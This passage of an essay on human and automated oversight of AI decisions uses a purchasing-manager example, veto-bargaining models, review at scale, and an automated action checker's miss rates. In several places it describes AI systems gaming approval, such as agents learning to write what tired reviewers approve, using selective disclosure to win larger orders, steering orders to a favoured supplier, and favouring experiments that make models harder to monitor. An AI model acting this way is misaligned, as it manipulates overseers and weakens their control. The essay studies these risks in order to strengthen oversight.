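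*Beyond AI advice* (2026) examined an arrangement in which a person and an AI system each decide alone, and a second person decides if they disagree. Suppose people are right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the AI is right 85% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The final answer is then right 91% of the time, and the second person is needed in only 29% of cases. In a comparison based on more than 50,000 human choices, this arrangement did better than giving people AI advice with explanations, except where people were no more accurate than a coin flip.

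The benefit of a second opinion depends on keeping it separate from the first. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with doctors, compared an AI system's diagnoses with the doctor's own. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's diagnoses included all three of the doctor's 48% of the time when it saw the doctor's view first, and 3% of the time when it gave its opinion first. An AI system that has read the manager's reasons for an order may therefore repeat her view instead of checking it.

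### Planted errors

Airports test baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and telling the screeners whether they spotted them. A company could similarly slip bad orders into the manager's queue, as long as its software blocks any she approves. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls such items "canaries" and suggests that missing one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining.

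Planting errors is a direct but slow way to measure the catch rate. If the manager catches 20 of 50 planted errors, her estimated catch rate is 40%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. If one order in a hundred is planted and she reviews 40 orders a day, collecting those 50 results would take 125 working days.

Planting errors also makes it easier to give the manager a reason to check carefully. When 0.1% of orders were bad and none were planted, she had reason to do so only if the penalty for approving a bad order exceeded $6,250. If the company plants errors in another 1% of orders, a penalty of about $570 is enough. She also sees bad orders more often, which may help her recognise real ones, and she promptly learns which planted errors she missed. Prompt feedback of this kind may have helped the programmers who reviewed AI-written code.

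This works only if the planted orders resemble real errors. If every one has a misspelled supplier name, the manager will learn to look for misspellings, and her score will rise while she misses inflated prices. The score would also mean little if the purchasing system had learned which bad orders she tends to miss. Planted errors are a form of workplace surveillance, and a manager who resents them might refuse doubtful orders just to protect her score.

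### Explanations and training

An explanation helps a reviewer if it makes mistakes easier to find, but it can do harm if it only makes the answer sound reasonable. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested both possibilities in three studies of 12 people each, using an agent that browses the web. In the first study, the agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. It described its steps at length, and people could correct it, but 10 of 12 attempts still ended with a wrong answer.

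The second study compared shorter displays. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Those who accepted wrong answers often said the process had seemed reasonable. The third study tested a new display based on these findings. It helped people find errors faster, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When people missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than with the old display. A display that raises confidence without improving accuracy is a poor basis for a sign-off, though twelve people are too few for precise estimates.

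Training has less direct evidence behind it. A medical review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, recommends that doctors practise with deliberately wrong AI advice, make a first assessment without AI, and pause when the AI contradicts what they see at the bedside. These recommendations are sensible, but the review offers no trial of such a programme.

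Ordinary experience doesn't replace this kind of training. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, moderately experienced radiologists rated only 25% of scans correctly when the system's suggestion was wrong, hardly more than beginners did. The first ten suggestions had all been correct, to build the radiologists' trust in the system. A new purchasing system might gain the manager's trust in the same way.

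### Protecting the overseer's skills

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising AI agents weakens the abilities people need to supervise them, much as Bainbridge warned about automated plants. They therefore want developers and employers to consider a reviewer's mental limits as important as the agent's abilities.

Under one set of proposals, developers would build in useful friction, such as a question about which assumption an approval depends on, and group related actions so that a person can judge them together. Employers would schedule breaks, rotate staff, and have reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI. Reviewers would also be separate from anyone who benefits from an approval, and would not have targets that reward speed.

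If the manager at the pump maker chose the supplier for two orders a week by herself, the company could also compare her choices with the system's and might discover a good supplier that the system never shows her. This would take a few hours of her time each week.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest some ways to spot a decline in review. An employer could watch for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, or for a reviewer who no longer asks for more information when the stakes rise. They warn that this is surveillance too, and that people may game any measure used to judge them. If review time were measured, for example, a manager could leave each order open for five minutes while she answered email.

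If a developer trains an agent to win approval, and tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, the agent may learn to write that way. This possible feedback loop fits what people know about training on measurable targets, but it remains a hypothesis.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper, so it argues for this set of measures without testing it. The evidence for the individual measures is uneven. Experiments support judging first, for example, but Mitchell and colleagues' proposal to check whether an agent's writing style changes as its reviewer tires is new. They expect the measures to work best together, which is plausible, but each one takes time, and a reviewer who must answer questions, take tests and log her reasons may end up doing those by reflex too.

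### Automated reviewers

Another AI system can check actions in place of a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such check, which skips actions that only read files or that edit files within the project. For other actions, a model first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking, then more carefully reconsiders any it flagged. The model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's arguments, so the agent can't persuade it to approve.

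Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted:

| Check | Overreaching actions missed | Ordinary actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Quick judgement alone | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Quick judgement, then reconsideration | 17% | 0.4% |

The second step removed most false alarms but let more overreaching actions through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who says "Clean up the PR" is asking the agent to tidy a proposed code change, and hasn't clearly permitted it to overwrite the project's history.

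Hossain and colleagues' recording program can also block actions by itself. Out of 120 attacks, it cut the number that caused unauthorised effects from 52 to 6 with one small model as the agent, and from 58 to 7 with another. Each agent completed four fewer of 120 harmless tasks. When the program had incomplete records and blocked every uncertain action, the agents completed only 77% of the harmless tasks.

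The case for replacing routine human approval with automated checks is that they examine every action equally thoroughly. In Anthropic's comparison, the automated check blocked many more dangerous commands than people did, and its performance did not decline as sessions grew longer. Automated checks also cost little per action and leave people more time for decisions that need their judgement.

The main argument against using a second AI system as a checker is that it may make the same mistakes as the system it checks. Suppose 10 of 1,000 orders are bad and the checker normally misses 11% of bad orders, or about one in this batch. If half the bad orders come from an error both systems make, such as treating two grades of steel as interchangeable, the checker misses those five and 11% of the rest, or about 5.6 in total. Using a model from another developer may help, but many models are trained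 on much of the same text. Human reviewers can share false beliefs too, but a single software update can introduce the same fault into every automated check at once.

An automated reviewer also has only the information its operator gives it. The manager may remember that a supplier's owner has just died, or object to a purchase for moral reasons that nobody wrote into the rules. If she stops reviewing orders, she loses practice at judging them. Anthropic advises that people still review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

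Comparing the cost of a check with the losses it prevents supports much the same division of work. If 1% of orders are bad and an order could lose $5,000, the manager's check costs $5 and is worth $40. After an automated check that removes 89% of bad orders, only about 0.11% of the remaining orders are bad, and her check is worth about $4.40, less than it costs. For an order that could lose $50,000, her check is still worth $44. These figures assume that the automated check removes 89% of bad orders at this company too, so someone has to keep testing it, including with errors that its developer did not choose.

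## How much control does the power to approve give?

The power to approve is a veto over someone else's proposal. A purchasing manager who can stop orders but not write them can only choose between the order in front of her and whatever happens if she refuses it. So even a manager who reads every order carefully may have little influence over what the company buys.

### Take it or leave it

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models officials who want the largest possible budget and voters who can only accept or reject what the officials propose. If the voters reject it, spending reverts to a level set in advance by law.

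Suppose the manager wants the company to hold $50,000 of housings and dislikes a surplus as much as an equal shortage. The purchasing system, which earns a better score for bulk discounts, aims for $90,000. If she refuses its proposal, the company has only the $20,000 of housings already on order. That is $30,000 below her ideal, so she will accept any total up to $30,000 above it. A system with this information proposes a total of $80,000, and she approves. She is fully informed and has made no mistake, but she is no better off than if she had refused.

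If the approver's ideal is *v*, the fallback is *q* and the system's ideal is *p*, where *q* < *v* < *p*, the result is the smaller of *p* and 2*v* − *q*. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) covers the case where the fallback is zero, in which the proposer asks for twice the approver's ideal, an outcome she finds exactly as good as the fallback.

| Fallback if she refuses | Most she will accept | What the system gets | Distance from her ideal |
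|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| $40,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $10,000 |
| $20,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 | $30,000 |
| $0 | $100,000 | $90,000 | $40,000 |

In the last row, the system gets its preferred outcome in full, though the manager has the same formal authority as in the first row. Romer and Rosenthal gave the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will agree to spend on a new one, even though the old bridge's condition doesn't affect how large the new one should be.

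### When refusal becomes expensive

A company can weaken its veto without changing any approval rule. While the pump maker employs a human buyer who could order $40,000 of housings by telephone, the system can't get the manager to approve more than $60,000. Having the buyer available improves the result even if he never places an order, so the company can easily overlook his value when it looks for savings. Once he has left and nobody else knows the suppliers, refusing the system's order may stop the factory.

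Delay is another drawback of refusing approval. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes how AI developers are passing research work, its review and some decisions to AI agents. It cites Anthropic's finding that about 80% of sessions with its model Claude is idle time spent waiting for a person. As the rest of the work gets faster, each hour of waiting holds up more work.

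Stricter approval rules can make this worse. In the 1970s American lawmakers proposed "zero-base" reviews that would make government programmes justify their whole budgets every few years. Romer and Rosenthal warned that this could help agencies whose work nobody wanted to lose, because the alternative to a large budget would then be no budget. They also showed that most voters may be better off if officials can levy some tax without their approval. By the same reasoning, the manager may have more control if $40,000 of housings arrives automatically each month than if nothing arrives without her approval, so long as the system can't change that standing order.

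### Where the proposer is weaker, or stronger

The system gains from this position only because its goals differ from the manager's. If its goal were also to buy $50,000 of housings, it would propose that amount whatever the fallback. If its target were $55,000, the manager would lose little. An operator with good reason to trust its system therefore has less need for a strong veto.

The calculation also assumes a single offer from a proposer that knows exactly what the approver will accept. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) examines a proposer that doesn't know this. If the risk of a veto is high enough, the proposer's best strategy can be to offer a range of options, and the approver then often gets her first choice. A new purchasing system might be in this position, but one with a year of the manager's approvals to learn from probably isn't.

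If the system can make further offers, the manager may refuse $80,000 to get a better one. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2022) analyses such refusals and finds that the proposer also learns something about the approver from them. Refusals work best when the approver can wait, and a manager can't wait if her factory runs out of housings on Friday.

A proposer has more power when the approver is poorly informed. Kim, Kim and Van Weelden (2023), in *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining*, showed that a proposer gains by revealing only part of the available information if its interests differ enough from the approver's. Suppose the company holds $50,000 of housings and the system aims for $70,000. Demand is strong in half of all months, when $70,000 is the right amount, and weak in the rest, when $30,000 is right. A manager who knew the level of demand would approve the $70,000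 stock half the time.

If the system reports strong demand in every strong month and in a third of the weak ones, its reports of strong demand are right 75% of the time. That accuracy is just enough for her to approve the larger order if the harm from a wrong amount grows with the square of the error. The system then gets the larger order approved in two-thirds of months, and on average she gains nothing from these orders.

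Some experimental evidence suggests that people follow an agent's preference. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had been secretly instructed to favour. How much the agent influenced these choices depends on how often people would have chosen the same option anyway.

### The limit of scale

A reviewer who spends five minutes on each decision can handle 96 in an eight-hour day without breaks. A company whose software makes 100,000 decisions a day would need about 1,042 such reviewers. If it had only one, that person would have 0.29 seconds for each decision, about a quarter of the time Cigna's doctors took.

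At $5 a check, reviewing every decision by a system that makes 100,000 a day would cost $500,000 a day. That could be worth paying if 1% of the decisions were bad and each bad one lost $5,000. It would make no sense for software that adjusts the prices of $20 books.

AI developers already review very little of what their own agents do. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Since the monitors flag only one or two records in a thousand, people read at most about one record in a million. OpenAI's published figures imply that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its coding agents' sessions received further review.

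The US patent office provides evidence of what happens when reviewers get less time. Wasserman told the US Senate that each promotion cuts a patent examiner's allotted hours per application by roughly 10% to 15%. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) followed individual examiners through these promotions and found that they scrutinised applications less and granted more of them. Experience might explain some of the lighter scrutiny, but the extra patents had below-average quality, which suggests that the examiners were also making more mistakes.

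Rushed review can make software look better than it is. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 decisions are bad. Reviewers who catch 60% of them report 600 errors, but if they are overloaded and catch only 20%, they report 200 and miss the other 800. A director who counted only reported errors would conclude that the software had improved.

Hiring more reviewers helps for a limited time if the work keeps growing. *Flow-by-Flow* calculates that when review work grows by 30% a year, doubling the reviewers' capacity delays overload by 2.6 years. Cutting the time per case by 95% delays it by 11.4 years. The calculation is meant for institutions that can't control how much work they receive, such as patent offices. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before.

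The pump maker does control how many decisions its software makes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that companies set a maximum load for each reviewer and slow or pause less important agents when the queue exceeds it. A company that does this may lose business to competitors that let their queues grow.

### Sampling, spending limits and plans

A company that can't review every decision can check a sample, limit what the software may spend, or approve its plans. For 100,000 decisions a day, the choices look like this:

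| Method | Reviewers needed | What it does well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every decision | 1,042 | Stops single bad decisions | Gradual patterns |
| Check a random 1% | About 10 | Reveals a change in the error rate | Nearly all single errors |
| Limit total spending | Almost none until the limit | Caps the money at risk | Harm that costs little at first |
| Approve eight plans, an hour each | 1 | Sets the direction of many decisions | Departures from the plan |

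If 1% of decisions are bad and reviewers catch 60% of the bad ones they see, they find about six of the day's 1,000 bad decisions in the sample, so sampling prevents very little directly. But if a software update raised the share of bad decisions from 0.1% to 1%, reviewers would go from finding fewer than one a day to about six, and someone would notice within days.

A spending limit works even if nobody is paying attention, as long as it applies to the total as well as to each order. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) suggests that software should involve a person when it detects unusual behaviour or costs that accumulate across many steps. A spending limit would not stop a $300 order for the wrong bolts, which could later make pumps fail.

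With plans, it matters who writes the first draft. If the manager writes that no supplier may receive more than 40% of the company's orders, she is proposing. If the system writes the plan and she can only accept it, she faces the same choice as before, but for 12,500 decisions at once. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that requiring fewer approvals moves the work of checking to setting the agent's authority beforehand and inspecting the result afterwards, when a short summary can hide the one step that mattered.

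### When deciding gets cheaper than checking

*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by the economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, explains why companies might deploy AI systems whose work they can't afford to check. For each task, the model compares two costs:

cost to automate = *i*/*K*

cost to verify = *wt*/*S*

Here *i* is how hard the task is to automate, *K* is the available computing power and knowledge, *w* is an expert's pay, *S* is the expert's stock of experience, and *t* is the time until the result shows whether the decision was right. That time may be milliseconds for a programming error or years for a bad investment.

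A company automates a task when that costs less than paying a person. It can afford to check the result when checking costs less than it is willing to spend. Catalini and colleagues call tasks that meet both conditions the "safe industrial zone", and those that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check the "runaway risk zone".

Suppose AI systems are the cheaper choice for 30% of tasks, and companies can afford to check 60% of tasks, with the same share for tasks that are easy to automate as for those that are hard. For the last row, suppose also that feedback times are spread evenly, so halving experience halves the share of tasks that companies can afford to check.

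| Situation | Automated | Automated and checked | Automated but unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30% | 18% | 12% |
| *K* doubles | 60% | 36% | 24% |
| *K* doubles again | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Experts' experience also halves | 100% | 30% | 70% |

Unchecked work grows even in the middle rows, where people are as good at checking as they were at the start.

A company can profit from leaving such work unchecked because other people bear part of the harm. Suppose using software instead of paying a person saves $50 per decision, a check costs $60, and an unchecked decision causes $80 of harm on average, of which the company bears $20. The company gains $30 per decision by using the software unchecked and loses $10 by using it with checks. When the harm to others is included, each unchecked decision produces a net loss of $30. If the company were liable for the whole $80, it would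 keep paying a person to decide.

The last row of the table reflects the loss of skill that follows when software takes over routine work, which Catalini and colleagues call the "missing junior loop". In the model, experience grows with time spent on that work or in simulated practice, and a fixed fraction of it fades each year. If that fraction is 10% and people spend 40% of their time on routine work, experience settles at 4 units. If software then takes over three-quarters of that work, experience falls to 2.8 units after five years and eventually to 1, so a company might not notice the decline until it was hard to reverse. Spending 30% of everyone's time on simulated practice would prevent the decline.

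Hiring has begun to move in the direction the model predicts. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) cites research reporting a 16% relative fall in employment among early-career workers in jobs exposed to AI, while employment of experienced workers held steady. Catalini and colleagues note that the fall was concentrated in jobs where AI mostly replaces work instead of assisting with it. It is too early to know whether this will leave fewer experts, because a shortage would take a decade or more to appear.

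### Could AI tools make checking cheap?

The model's pessimistic conclusion depends on human checking staying slow, which is partly true by definition. Once software can measure whether a result is right, Catalini and colleagues count the check as ordinary automated work rather than human verification, so only slow checks remain in the human category. How much checking falls into that category is an open question, and the model does not estimate it.

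The formula may also overstate the cost of long waits. It multiplies an expert's pay by the time until the result is known, on the grounds that the expert is responsible throughout. But if an expert approves a supplier whose housings might crack in four years, she doesn't spend four years on the decision. An insurer might take on that risk for far less than four years of her pay.

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Catalini and colleagues give mathematical proofs and the shapes of proteins as examples. In purchasing, software can confirm at once that a price, quantity and delivery date match the quote, but not that the supplier will still be in business in four years.

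*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* sets the standard that checking a proposal should take less effort than accepting it uncritically, which is hard to meet when accepting takes one click. Better tools also don't always improve judgement. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a display that made people faster and more confident, but no more accurate.

A tool also doesn't help a reviewer who sees no reason to use it. *Counting the Bandages* describes a test in which reviewers checked draft client briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When the instructions gave the true error rate, every review included a lookup and no wrong figure reached the client. When the instructions gave the rate as 3%, 29 of 40 reviews included no lookup, and 22.5% of briefs reached the client with a wrong figure. Every review that included a lookup of the relevant line corrected the error, so the difference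 came from how much reviewers checked. Understating the error rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost an average of 135 minutes later. The test doesn't show how well people find errors that are much rarer.

Catalini and colleagues expect better monitoring tools and simulated practice to slow the decline. They are more sceptical of letting AI systems do the checking, because systems that make the same errors can make the proportion of verified work look higher than it is. Their argument is therefore strongest for decisions that nobody can test until the results appear years later. It is weak for the many routine decisions that software can check against a reliable record.

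### Options that never reach the reviewer

Even unlimited time to check orders wouldn't give the manager better options. Suppose one supplier would save the company $100,000, but the system proposes another that would save $10,000. The order has no errors and is better than no order, so she is right to approve it. Her catch rate can be 100% while the company misses out on $90,000 in savings. To find the better supplier, she would have to search herself or get a proposal from someone else. Romer and Rosenthal attributed the proposer's power to such "barriers to entry" against rival proposals. A second purchasing system would help if it searched independently, but a copy of the first might leave out the same supplier.

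The same problem could arise in AI research, where people still set the priorities. Pistillo and colleagues worry about what will happen if agents choose which questions to investigate. An agent with divergent goals could propose only sound experiments but favour designs that make future models harder to monitor. A scientist who judged each experiment on its merits would have no reason to reject any of them.

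### Harm from many acceptable decisions

Some harm is visible only in the total of many decisions. The pump maker spends $20 million a year on materials, say in 500 orders of $40,000. Its purchasing system adds 1.5%, or $600, to each order by steering it to a favoured supplier. If refusing an order and searching again would cost $700 in delays, the manager is right to approve every order, yet the company loses $300,000 a year. Replacing the system might cost $100,000 and be well worth it, but the manager is asked only whether to approve each order.

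The approver might not notice the extra $600. If prices normally vary by about 5% from order to order, an increase of 1.5% can't be distinguished from that variation in a single order. Averaged over 500 orders, the random variation shrinks to about 0.2%, so the increase stands out. An auditor with a year of orders and a reliable record of market prices could find it in an afternoon, even if a careful approver had missed it.

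Other harms don't build up so evenly. Suppose the system always picks the cheapest supplier, and the same one is usually cheapest by about $100. Each order saves money, but after two years the other suppliers have stopped making that housing, and the remaining one raises its price by 20%. By then, the manager has no other supplier to turn to if she refuses an order, so her earlier approvals have also weakened her veto. A rule that reserves some orders for a second supplier would prevent this, but someone has to foresee the danger and accept the small extra cost.

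When the decisions belong to different companies, even a good internal audit can miss a risk the companies create together. If fifty pump makers move their orders to the same steel mill, each may have chosen sensibly, but a fire at the mill would stop production at all of them. Each company's auditor sees only one contract with a reliable supplier. A regulator or an insurer would need records from many of the fifty to see the risk.
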